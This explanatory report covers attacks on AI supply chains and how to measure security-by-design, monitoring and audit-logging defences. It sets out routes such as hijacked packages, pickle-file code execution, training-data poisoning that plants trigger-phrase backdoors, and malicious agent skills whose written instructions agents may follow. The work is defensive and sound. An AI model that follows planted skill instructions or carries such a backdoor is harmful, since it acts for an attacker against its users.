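# Security-by-design, continuous monitoring and audit logging against AI supply-chain attacks: how well they work and how to measure it

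## How AI supply chains are attacked and what the three defences do

Almost everyone who builds an AI system uses parts made by others. A company building a customer assistant, for example, may take software packages from public registries, download a model that somebody else trained, and connect it to tools from other suppliers. These parts, the datasets used to develop the model, and the services that build and run the product make up the AI supply chain. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters something in this chain that the company already trusts, and the company then installs or runs it.

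Defenders have three broad kinds of measure. Security-by-design means building a system, before it runs, so that whole classes of attack are impossible or can do little damage. Continuous monitoring watches components and running systems and raises alerts. Audit logging keeps a protected record of who or what took each action, and when. All three take money and staff time, so it matters how much each one reduces harm and how to measure that reduction.

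### From parts to production

Developers building a customer-support assistant, for example, start with packages, which are bundles of reusable code from a registry such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) or, for JavaScript, npm. The packages a project requests by name are its direct dependencies. These usually need other packages, which need more in turn, and all of those are the project's transitive dependencies.

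The next component is the model weights, the file of numbers that a model learned in training. For an open model, the likely source is Hugging Face, a public hub. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.1 million models there. The model was trained on datasets that the developers may never see. The developers may add a smaller dataset of their own to adapt the model, and a store of help articles for it to search.

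A build pipeline then automatically fetches all this, tests it, packages it and sends it to production. The pipeline needs keys to the registries and production servers, which makes it a very attractive target. Finally, the assistant gets tools, such as for looking up orders or issuing refunds, and perhaps agent skills, which are folders of written instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts it can run.

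NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that Australia issued jointly with New Zealand and six other governments, adds hardware and outside services to the list. For agents, the list is never complete. *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent that searches for hotels, reads a blog post, and downloads a Python library because the post recommended it. Nobody could have inspected that library before deployment, because nobody knew the agent would download it.

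Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, built a reference stack to measure how much software AI systems depend on. They listed the jobs that software does in an AI system, such as coordinating training runs or storing searchable text, and used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job. They kept only the 48 projects whose use in production was documented by a primary source, such as a lab's engineering blog. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the transitive packages add 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

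The stack is a composite, and a small application that rents a model over the internet would carry far less code. In other respects the count is too low, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components, their dependency graph omits links to graphics drivers and the operating system, and lines of code do not measure datasets or weights. The order of magnitude is still useful because it shows that no team will read all 300 million lines of third-party code.

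### The routes of attack

The simplest attack is to publish a malicious package whose name is one typo away from a popular one, so that developers install it by mistake. Douglas (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, gives the example of "Reuests", which imitates the Python library Requests. A newer variant exploits language models, which sometimes invent plausible names for packages that do not exist. An attacker can register those names in advance. Yang and colleagues point to evidence that the invented names are predictable and recur across models and prompts, which helps attackers choose which ones to register.

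Checking the spelling of a package's name does not help once an attacker has the credentials to publish the real package, because the malicious version arrives as an ordinary update under the right name and from the right account. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported that attackers used compromised GitHub tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models. A month later, somebody with publishing access put a credential stealer into Microsoft's official agent framework. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package.

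An attacker can also compromise the build pipeline, so that it inserts malicious code into the output even though the source code may look clean. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the output still carries a valid signature, because the legitimate build system produced it. The pipeline is also a good place to steal keys. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), citing an analysis by the security company Aikido, reports that attackers planted malicious changes in 8,093 GitHub repositories between 10 and 12 November 2026, and edited existing build scripts in 7,309 of them. After the script had run, they restored the repository, in one case within four minutes, so anyone who inspected it afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

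Opening a model file can run an attacker's code. Many models are saved in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file is a small program whose instructions Python executes to rebuild the saved object. An instruction can import and call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the machine. Formats that store only weights have existed for years, but *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle models in March 2025. Repositories with pickle models were downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month.

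Some models have designs too unusual for the standard library to support, so they need custom Python code even when their weights are stored in a safe format. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Users have to turn on an option to trust the code, which then runs with the same privileges as any other program they run. The code's author may be an attacker, or an attacker may have taken over a reputable author's account.

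Poisoning requires no malicious code. The attacker plants documents in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. People had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

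The backdoor in those runs only made the model produce gibberish, so they are good evidence of how little data an attacker needs but much weaker evidence of how much harm an attack could do. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues adapted an existing model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

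An attacker with access to a model's weights can tamper with them directly, and this is hard to detect. With ordinary software, a suspicious user can often rebuild the program from source and compare the two files. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this doesn't work for trained models, because two runs of the same training procedure yield different weights. A matching checksum proves only that the file has not changed since it was published, not how it was produced.

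Malicious agent skills combine several of these problems. A skill runs on the user's own machine with the user's full privileges. Both its scripts and its written instructions can do harm, since the agent may follow those instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill presented as a calculator that contains code giving the attacker a remote command line. A harmless skill can also become malicious later. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven abandoned repositories, still listed in skill indexes, that an attacker could take over, affecting 121 skills.

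### Vulnerabilities, malicious components and incidents

Any claim that a defence works needs a count that fell, but counts of "threats" often combine vulnerabilities, malicious components and incidents, which should be counted separately. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *vulnerability* in its glossary as a weakness that somebody could exploit. It is usually an honest mistake and may never be exploited. A malicious component is designed to cause harm, so it does not depend on a mistake. An incident occurs when somebody exploits a vulnerability or runs a malicious component and breaches the security of a real system.

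Public databases already separate vulnerabilities from malicious packages. Douglas explains that vulnerability identifiers begin with "CVE-" and malicious-package identifiers with "MAL-". The malicious-packages database of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, explicitly excludes vulnerability reports. The remedies also differ. Companies usually address a vulnerability by updating quickly to the fixed version. But a company that installs every update within an hour of its release is also among the first to install a malicious one, so fast updating can reduce the number of vulnerabilities while increasing the number of malicious packages.

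Studies of agent skills have found far more vulnerable skills than malicious ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills and found a vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Liu and colleagues searched 98,380 skills for malicious ones. They used pattern matching to select 4,287 candidates, then ran each in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills searched. The two results are compatible because most vulnerabilities come from carelessness. The 0.16% figure is probably somewhat too low, since the researchers did not run skills that matched no pattern.

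The choice of detector matters just as much. Marketplace scanners labelled 46.8% of skills suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects around them, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of the flagged cases, not of all skills. I would not read it as the true rate of malice, because a malicious skill inside a mature, plausible project would pass the same check.

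The number of malicious components also doesn't show how many attackers there are. One actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected from ClawHub likewise came from a few large campaigns. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills, but counts renamed copies as separate skills. If one prolific uploader stops, the number of malicious skills can halve while the danger to a particular company hardly changes.

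For ordinary packages, *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) cites a total from the software company Sonatype of more than 1.2 million malicious packages across four registries. This total is also cumulative, so it can only rise, and it doesn't show how many of the packages were installed. Yet SC Media reports that just one package, published by an AI agent during a test, ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

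### One attack, three defences

Security-by-design can prevent an attack or limit its effects even if nobody notices the attack, but designers have to foresee the attack route. NIST's glossary entry *continuous monitoring* defines the term as ongoing awareness that supports decisions about risk. Such monitoring can detect an attack in time for someone to act, but it gives no protection if nobody acts on the alert. The US cybersecurity agency CISA defines an audit log in *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) as a chronological record of system activities. Investigators can use it to reconstruct an attack afterwards.

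A hypothetical attack on the support assistant illustrates how the three defences divide the work. At 09:00 on a Tuesday, an attacker with a stolen token publishes a new version of a small package that the assistant uses to split up documents. The new version works as expected but also copies every key it can find to an outside server. The company's pipeline installs it at 11:00, and at noon the attacker starts reading customer records with one of the keys. The registry removes the package at 17:00. The exposure window, from release to removal, is eight hours.

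Secure design could have stopped this attack at 11:00. If the developers had pinned the package to an exact version, the pipeline would have ignored the new release. If they had forgotten to pin it but had allowed the pipeline to contact only approved addresses, the malicious code would have run but could not have sent the keys to the attacker. If the keys had expired within an hour, they would have been useless to the attacker by the time the reading began.

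Monitoring can detect the attack a little later. Suppose an alert at 11:02 shows the build server contacting an unfamiliar address. If an engineer cancels the keys by 11:30, the attacker has had access for half an hour and has read nothing. If nobody acts on the alert until Wednesday morning, the attacker has had access to the customer records for most of a day. The dwell time, from first entry to detection, depends here on staffing at least as much as on software.

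On Wednesday the company needs its logs to find out which builds installed the bad version, which keys that version could read, and what the attacker did with them. Good records let the company replace the right keys and inform the right customers. Otherwise it has to replace everything or guess, and the attacker can get back in with any key it overlooks. Logging can therefore prevent a second theft, though not the first. The records have to be stored where the attacker cannot erase them.

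The relative importance of each defence depends on the route of attack. For poisoned data, NCSC New Zealand advises that prevention is often more effective than detection, since tampering is hard to spot in a very large dataset. Monitoring and audit logging can use the same telemetry (raw records of processes, network connections and sign-ins), both to trigger alerts and to help investigators later.

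Suppose the company adopts all three defences after that Tuesday and records no thefts in the following year. Pinning may have prevented them, but it may also be that no attacker tried, or that one succeeded unnoticed. Better monitoring can even increase the number of recorded incidents while actual harm falls, because the company discovers incidents it would once have missed. To measure how much each defence reduces harm, the company needs to estimate what would have happened without it, and it can't do that from a count of incidents alone.

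## Ranking the risks and recording a baseline

To decide which parts of its AI supply chain to protect first, a company lists the components, works out who could attack each one and how much damage an attack would do, and ranks the risks. It then measures and records its current security before changing anything, because without that baseline nobody can tell later whether a control made a difference.

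### Listing the components

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) sorts the parts of an AI system into data, models, programs and infrastructure. For each part, the company records who created, hosts and uses it. These are often different organisations, and an attacker who controls one may be able to change the part. For example, some large training datasets are only lists of web links. The compiler of the list doesn't control the pages, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and choose what the next person to download the dataset receives from that domain.

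Sheh and Geappen give the example of a hospital buying a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital negotiates with the firm that sets up the system, but it also depends on whoever trained the model and whoever hosts it. The chatbot might use a medical model and silently fall back on a general one when the medical model is unavailable. An inventory that listed only the medical model would then miss a component that sometimes answers doctors' questions. Sheh and Geappen have not yet tested how well their scheme works in practice.

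A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory, and tools can generate one for an AI model automatically. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an open-source generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator also scores each bill for completeness. The average score was 54.3 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7. Every bill included the model's name and version, but only 39% named a dataset and only 10% contained a safety-risk assessment. Almost all had text in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had anything other than a placeholder there.

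Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every bill. Some publishers surely state an intended use, so the generator probably failed to extract it. Either way, an automatic inventory identifies a model well but gives little information about where it came from. Staff have to fill in the missing fields by hand, and should write "unknown" where they cannot find the answer.

### Scoring the risks

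The usual way to score a risk is to multiply likelihood by loss:

expected yearly loss = successful attacks per year × loss per attack

The table applies this to four components of the customer-support assistant from the previous section. The figures are invented. A frequency of 0.2 means one successful attack every five years.

| Component | Who could attack it | Attacks per year | Loss per attack | Expected yearly loss | Range if the frequency is wrong by a factor of ten |
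|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Anyone who steals a maintainer's publishing token | 0.2 | $300,000 | $60,000 | $6,000–$600,000 |
| Build pipeline | Anyone who can alter a build script | 0.02 | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | $4,000–$400,000 |
| Downloaded model | The uploader, or a thief with the uploader's password | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,000–$100,000 |
| Company's own training examples | An employee or contractor who can edit them | 0.01 | $200,000 | $2,000 | $200–$20,000 |

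Losses are much easier to estimate than frequencies, because the company can work out the cost of replacing keys, shutting down the service and informing customers. Few companies have suffered enough of these attacks to know their own rate, and a guess can easily be ten times too high or too low. If the guess is ten times too high for one component and ten times too low for another, correcting both can reverse their order when their scores differ by less than a factor of 100. The largest gap in the table is a factor of 30, so the four components could belong in any order.

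Some rankings are still much more likely than others. Suppose that the errors are independent and log-normal (symmetrical when measured as multiples), and that each true frequency has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of ten of the estimate. Then there is a 96% chance that the packages are a bigger risk than the training examples, an 82% chance that they are a bigger risk than the model, and only a 58% chance that they are a bigger risk than the pipeline. The company can safely rank the training examples last, but it has little reason to argue about which of the top two comes first. A surge in attacks that multiplied all four frequencies equally would not change the ranking.

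The ranges also help in choosing controls. Suppose pinning package versions costs $2,000 a year and halves the risk from packages. On the central estimate, it cuts expected losses by $30,000 a year, and it still cuts them by $3,000 if attacks are ten times rarer than the company thinks. The company can go ahead without more research. If a control with the same effect cost $20,000 a year, it would lose money at the low end of the range, so a better estimate would be worth getting first.

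Published vulnerability scores are not enough to rank the risks. The best known, CVSS, rates how severe a flaw is. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC sorts flaws by how urgently they need action. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) measured agreement between such systems with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things, and sorting scores into ten bins means that even scores in neighbouring bins count as disagreements.

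But *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found that even two versions of CVSS often rated the same vulnerability differently in a sample of 113. Switching systems can therefore reorder a company's whole list when the risks haven't changed. These systems also rate only vulnerabilities, so they are little help in ranking risks such as a stolen publishing token or a poisoned dataset.

### Scoring the controls

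Another approach, from *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), scores the strength of the defences instead of guessing frequencies. An assessor looks for evidence of each control in specified files and scores it from 0 to 3, with 0 for a control that leaves no evidence. For version pinning, 0 means that the project pins no versions, 1 that it pins some, 2 that it pins them all without verifying them, and 3 that it pins and verifies them all.

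Fixed rules then turn these scores into a feasibility level for each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures against them. A countermeasure is rated by its weakest control if it needs all of its controls, and by its strongest if any one of them is enough. Feasibility levels run from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for an attacker, and a technique gets a 3 if even one core countermeasure is missing.

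Huang and colleagues tried this on five open-source AI projects and 54 techniques. They used only the 15 of the scheme's 62 controls for which a public code repository can supply evidence. For each project, they multiplied every feasibility level by an impact level fixed at 2 and added up the results. The highest possible total is 324.

They then recalculated the total as if up to eight controls had the top score. It fell by between 7% (from 198 to 184 for KServe, a system for running models) and 18% (from 324 to 266 for a small example project). In every project, at least one technique stayed at the highest feasibility level because some core countermeasure was still missing. They also added an automatic bill of materials and a code scanner to copies of two projects. In each copy, one of the 54 techniques moved down one level, which lowers the total by about 1%.

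The scores depend somewhat on who assigns them. Two assessors independently scored the 15 controls in two projects, and agreed exactly on 60% of the 30 scores and to within one level on 97%. The exception was KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. The scores also depend on the scoring rules. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as indispensable, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements.

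Nobody has compared these scores with outcomes, and Huang and colleagues state that the framework doesn't predict incident rates. They verified that strengthening a control can never raise a technique's feasibility level, which rules out one kind of mistake in the rules but doesn't show that projects with lower totals suffer fewer attacks. The scores are therefore useful as a dated record of which controls were in place, but they can't supply the frequencies for a risk table. The next section covers research comparing a different rating, the OpenSSF Scorecard, with vulnerability counts.

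### Which problems developers report and solve

Developers' discussions give some evidence of which problems occur. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million posts about AI projects from Hugging Face and GitHub. Security keywords such as "vulnerability" appeared in about 1% of them. A language model trained to recognise security discussions raised the share to 14%, or 312,868 posts. They sampled these, discarded the 13% that were false alarms, and read the remaining 753 closely, recording each security issue and proposed solution.

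| Area | Issues | Solutions | Solutions per 100 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| External tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

In the last column, Nguyen and colleagues counted solutions that developers discussed, some of which were only suggestions, so it is not a fix rate. A solution can also belong to a different area from the problem it solves. In one case, attackers could deceive a model with specially prepared images, and the proposed remedy was ordinary input checking, which counts as software. Even so, with only six solutions for 77 data issues, there is probably a real shortage of remedies.

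The largest group of issues, with 325 mentions, was incompatibility between files, libraries and machines. Nguyen and colleagues include these because a crash makes a system unavailable, but many security teams would call them ordinary bugs. Insecure dependencies, which are closer to this report's subject, had 201 mentions, most often for outdated packages with known flaws. Unsafe loading of files, such as the pickle files described earlier, had 85 mentions.

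Copying these frequencies into a risk table would be a mistake because the number of discussions understates attacks designed to stay hidden. Users notice a crash immediately and report it, but with a well-made backdoor in a dataset they see nothing to report.

Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about 0.1%, cited a CVE identifier. Many discussions don't describe a distinct flaw, so this figure doesn't measure the share of flaws in AI projects that vulnerability databases cover. But a baseline that counted only CVEs would leave out most of the security problems developers discuss.

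### Measuring outcomes

Eight measures are in common use.

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | Number of distinct flaws reported in a period | Rises when people search harder |
| Vulnerabilities per unit of code | Flaws reported ÷ thousands of lines of code | Falls when a project adds harmless code |
| Share exploited | Flaws that attackers are known to have used ÷ flaws reported | Falls when researchers report more flaws, even if attacks continue |
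| Time to fix | Time of installing the fix − time of learning of the flaw | Omits flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Exposure window | Time of removal or blocking − time of release | Ignores how many people installed the component |
| Dwell time | Time of detection − time of first entry | Omits intrusions that nobody has detected |
| Systems reached | Number of distinct systems that ran the malicious component | Hard to count, and downloads are a poor substitute |
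| Attack success rate | Successful test attacks ÷ test attacks attempted | Depends on the number of tries and on who judges success |

Some of these metrics can get worse when security improves. Suppose a product has 40 known flaws in 400,000 lines of code, or 0.1 per thousand lines. The developers remove 200,000 unneeded lines, which contain ten of the flaws. The product is safer, but it now has 0.15 flaws per thousand lines. Average dwell time can also rise when detection improves. If a company has found two intrusions that each lasted two days, and then uses better logs to find a third that began 200 days ago, the average rises from two days to 68.

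The share of vulnerabilities exploited has a similar problem, because it can stay flat or even fall while attackers exploit more flaws, if the number disclosed grows fast enough. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of two-thirds in the monthly rate. But the number disclosed each month also doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The trend also depends on which list of exploited vulnerabilities is used. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported in July that the US government's catalogue showed no rise.

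A company should compare how long it takes to fix vulnerabilities with how long attackers take to exploit them. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, quoted in Business Standard, put the average time to exploit at 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026. A company that consistently installed fixes in 48 hours would have been faster than the average attacker in 2025 but slower in 2026.

A company can measure attack success rates by, for example, planting harmless imitations of malicious packages and counting how many get through. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines such rates for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into complying with harmful requests. It warns that rates based on different numbers of attempts aren't directly comparable, which is also true of supply-chain tests. If each attempt succeeds independently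 with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 1% chance per attempt, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. So if each attempt has a 10% chance and testers make ten attempts before a new control but only three after it, the chance of at least one success falls from 65% to 27% even if the control does nothing.

The other warning concerns the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. On average,

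measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures that the judge wrongly calls successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time for each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other.

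### Why reported counts mislead

Nobody can report a flaw that nobody has found. The number of reports therefore depends on two things:

reported = present × probability of being found and reported

Suppose a product contains 100 flaws and each has a 0.3 probability of being reported, which gives 30 reports. The company then adopts security-by-design controls and also buys a better scanner. The flaws fall to 70, but the probability rises to 0.5, which gives 35 reports. Anyone who judged the controls by the reports would conclude that they had made things worse, because reports rose 17% even though flaws fell 30%.

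This is happening across the software industry. Business Standard reports that a July 2026 update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 vulnerabilities, against 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google found 401 of them itself, thanks to better AI models and more investment in looking for flaws. Chrome's code can hardly have become 39 times worse in a year, so nearly all of the increase must come from a higher probability of finding flaws.

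The totals are also hard to predict. In June, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, expected about 66,000 CVEs for the whole year. The count had already passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Some of the increase that FIRST described in June came from organisations adding old flaws to their records. A dip, too, is often unrelated to security and occurs because the people who process reports were ill or on holiday (Help Net Security, 2026).

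The best remedy is to keep a complete copy of the old product. The company in the example could then run the new scanner on both versions. It would find about 50 flaws in the old one (100 × 0.5) and 35 in the new one, which correctly shows a fall of 30%. This works only if the scanner finds the same share of the flaws in both versions. If the developers used the same scanner to decide what to fix, most of the remaining flaws will be ones it misses, and the improvement will look bigger than it is. The comparison should therefore use a scanner or a team that had no part in the fixing.

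A company can also estimate how many flaws it is missing by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and the other finds 20, with six on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 20, or 30%, so its 30 flaws are probably about 30% of the total, which would be about 100. The real total is usually somewhat higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones.

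### What to put in the baseline record

A usable record lets somebody else repeat every measurement later. It should contain:

- The inventory, with the exact version and checksum of every component, the creator and host of each, and "unknown" wherever nobody could find out.
- A stored copy of the product itself, including its packages, model files and build settings, so that the company can scan it again with later tools.
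- The name, version and settings of every scanner, the date of its vulnerability database, and roughly how many hours people spent searching.
- The risk table, with a range for each frequency and a note of where the estimate came from.
- A score for each control, with the file or setting that justifies it. Two people should score independently, and the record should keep both scores.
- The raw dates behind each outcome measure (release, installation, discovery, fix), including flaws that are still open. An average can't be recalculated under a different definition, but a list of dates can.
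- The rules for any test attacks, including the number of tries and how the testers judged success.
- A list of the systems that had monitoring and logs at the time. If only half of the servers had them, a count of zero incidents says nothing about the other half.

The scans and scores can describe a single day, but incidents are too rare for that. The incident record should cover at least the past year, preferably longer, because a before-and-after comparison needs enough events to tell improvement from luck.

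## Security-by-design frameworks and the evidence that they reduce vulnerabilities

Governments and industry groups have published several security-by-design frameworks, which are lists of practices to adopt. They help companies spot gaps, but there is little evidence that adopting a whole framework reduces vulnerabilities. One study of thousands of software packages even found more reported vulnerabilities in those with better security practices. The evidence is much stronger for removing a single class of flaw, as Google has almost done with memory errors in new Android code.

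### What the frameworks require

The broadest framework is NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF)*, which applies to software of any kind. It sorts practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting code from tampering, producing software with few vulnerabilities, and responding to the vulnerabilities that remain. Each practice consists of tasks, with optional examples of how to carry them out. NIST describes the framework as a starting point to adapt, not a checklist. Two companies can therefore both follow the SSDF while doing different things, which makes its effects hard to study.

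The current version of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is 1.1, published in February 2022. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, with extra practices and tasks for people who develop AI models. The profile supplements the framework, so developers need both.

NIST released a public draft of *SSDF Version 1.2* in December 2025. According to a NIST presentation, the draft adds a practice for continually improving a company's security processes and another for making software updates robust and reliable. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but its project page, updated on 13 April, still listed 1.1 as the final version.

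The Build track of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) defines four levels of protection against tampering with a package. Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires a provenance statement that records how the package was built. The statement helps catch mistakes, but an attacker could forge it because it doesn't have to be signed. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the statement, so customers can detect a file that was altered after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform to prevent tampering during the build.

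In the hypothetical attack on the support assistant, somebody with a stolen token published a malicious version of a text-splitting package. If the attacker built that version on a laptop, it would have no signed statement from the project's usual build platform, and a customer who checked for one would reject it. But if the attacker put the malicious code into the project's source repository, the platform would build it and sign an accurate statement, even at level 3, because the build levels don't cover that route. Version 1.2 of SLSA, released in November 2025, adds a separate Source Track for threats that arise while people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025).

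A company should judge the SLSA build levels by the number of tampered packages they keep out, not by a vulnerability count, because a securely built program can still contain many mistakes. A vulnerability count is a fair test of the SSDF, because NIST states that following the framework's practices should reduce the number of vulnerabilities in released software.

The SSDF's main text and SLSA cover software in general, while the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) concentrates on AI. The coalition, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and treats making a model separately from using one that somebody else made. It lists countermeasures for each threat. For example, it recommends that two people review the code that defines a model, to stop an insider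 from planting a backdoor there.

Some of these threats have no close equivalent in ordinary software. Training a large model takes a long time, so developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. An insider could alter the latest checkpoint and then force training to restart from it. An insider could also change how much of the training data comes from each source. If the intended mix were 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums, raising the forums' share would give more influence to anyone who had planted text there, even though no document had been altered. The coalition therefore recommends signing checkpoints and keeping a tamper-proof record of the mix.

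Its threat tables describe each attack's impact in words but don't estimate how likely the attack is or how much a countermeasure reduces the risk. A company can therefore use them to add threats to its risk table, but not to quantify the risks.

The Australian-led guidance mentioned in the first section is useful to buyers as well as developers because, for most risks, it includes a question to ask suppliers, such as how they make sure that nobody has tampered with a saved model. It also recommends testing outside data on isolated systems before using it, and keeping a registry of approved model versions. The agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise. They also warn that it can be hard to verify how well the growing range of AI security tools works.

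| Framework | Current version | Main concern | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF | 1.1 (February 2022), with 1.2 in draft | Vulnerabilities in any software | The company's own account of each practice |
| Generative-AI profile of the SSDF | July 2024 | The same, for AI models | The same |
| SLSA | 1.2 (November 2025) | Tampering with source code and builds | A signed provenance statement |
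| Coalition for Secure AI | 1.0 (June 2025) | Threats to data, models, applications and infrastructure | Signatures and records of where data and models came from |
| Australian-led guidance | October 2025, updated March 2026 | Choosing and managing AI suppliers | Bills of materials and suppliers' answers |

Both AI documents tell companies to use bills of materials. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports that CISA and its partners replaced the 2021 American list of minimum contents for these bills in July 2026. A bill must now also name each component's licence, the algorithm behind its checksum, and the tool that generated the bill. A new signature field lets recipients confirm that nobody has altered the bill, but not that it was accurate in the first place. CISA added no fields for AI, and referred readers to guidance that the G7 countries published in May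 2026.

### Testing a model as well as describing it

A bill of materials describes a model but doesn't test it. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports three pilot projects in which a team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory tried to add that testing.

In the first pilot, the team designed a detailed bill of materials for AI, with ten categories of information. They found that completing the form didn't ensure that anybody understood the model's security. Many entries relied on the publisher's own claims, and filling in the form by hand would have taken too much work for many models. In the second pilot, they applied the form to the laboratory's internal AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released. The team concluded that a list of components can't show how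 they combine to create an exploitable vulnerability.

For the third pilot, they developed AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), in which a scanner collects evidence from the model itself. AIRS has 41 fields in five categories and covers 22 threats that a scanner could look for in a model's files or behaviour. It does not cover threats from the surrounding system, such as a dangerous tool connected to the model.

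Nathanson and colleagues tested AIRS on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The scanner rejected any file format that could run code and compared each weight file's checksum with the expected one. In two test attacks, it blocked an unsafe PyTorch file and a weight file in which the team had changed a single byte.

These tests show that the two checks were working, but the tests were easy. Any scanner that compared checksums would have stopped the second attack. A model with a backdoor trained into it would pass both checks if it were saved in a safe format and published with a matching checksum.

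AIRS also looks for hidden problems of this kind by running the model in isolation and measuring the probability it assigns to various texts. An unusually high probability can be a sign that a text was in the training data. Nathanson and colleagues treat these results as leads to investigate, not as proof that a model is safe. They leave designing an overall risk score to future work.

The pilot measured whether a scanner ran its checks correctly on one model. It did not compare organisations that used AIRS with those that didn't, so its results can't be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities or incidents the framework prevents.

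### Do better practices go with fewer vulnerabilities?

For ordinary packages, at least one study uses vulnerabilities as the outcome. It relies on the OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that automatically checks a project's GitHub repository for signs of good security practice. The tool scores each practice from 0 to 10, then calculates an overall score that gives more weight to the practices that matter most for risk.

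In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) compared these scores with the number of vulnerabilities reported in each package. They started with scores for 958,547 npm and PyPI packages and searched two public databases for vulnerability reports. The study covers only the 2,422 packages, about 0.25%, that had a vulnerability meeting their criteria.

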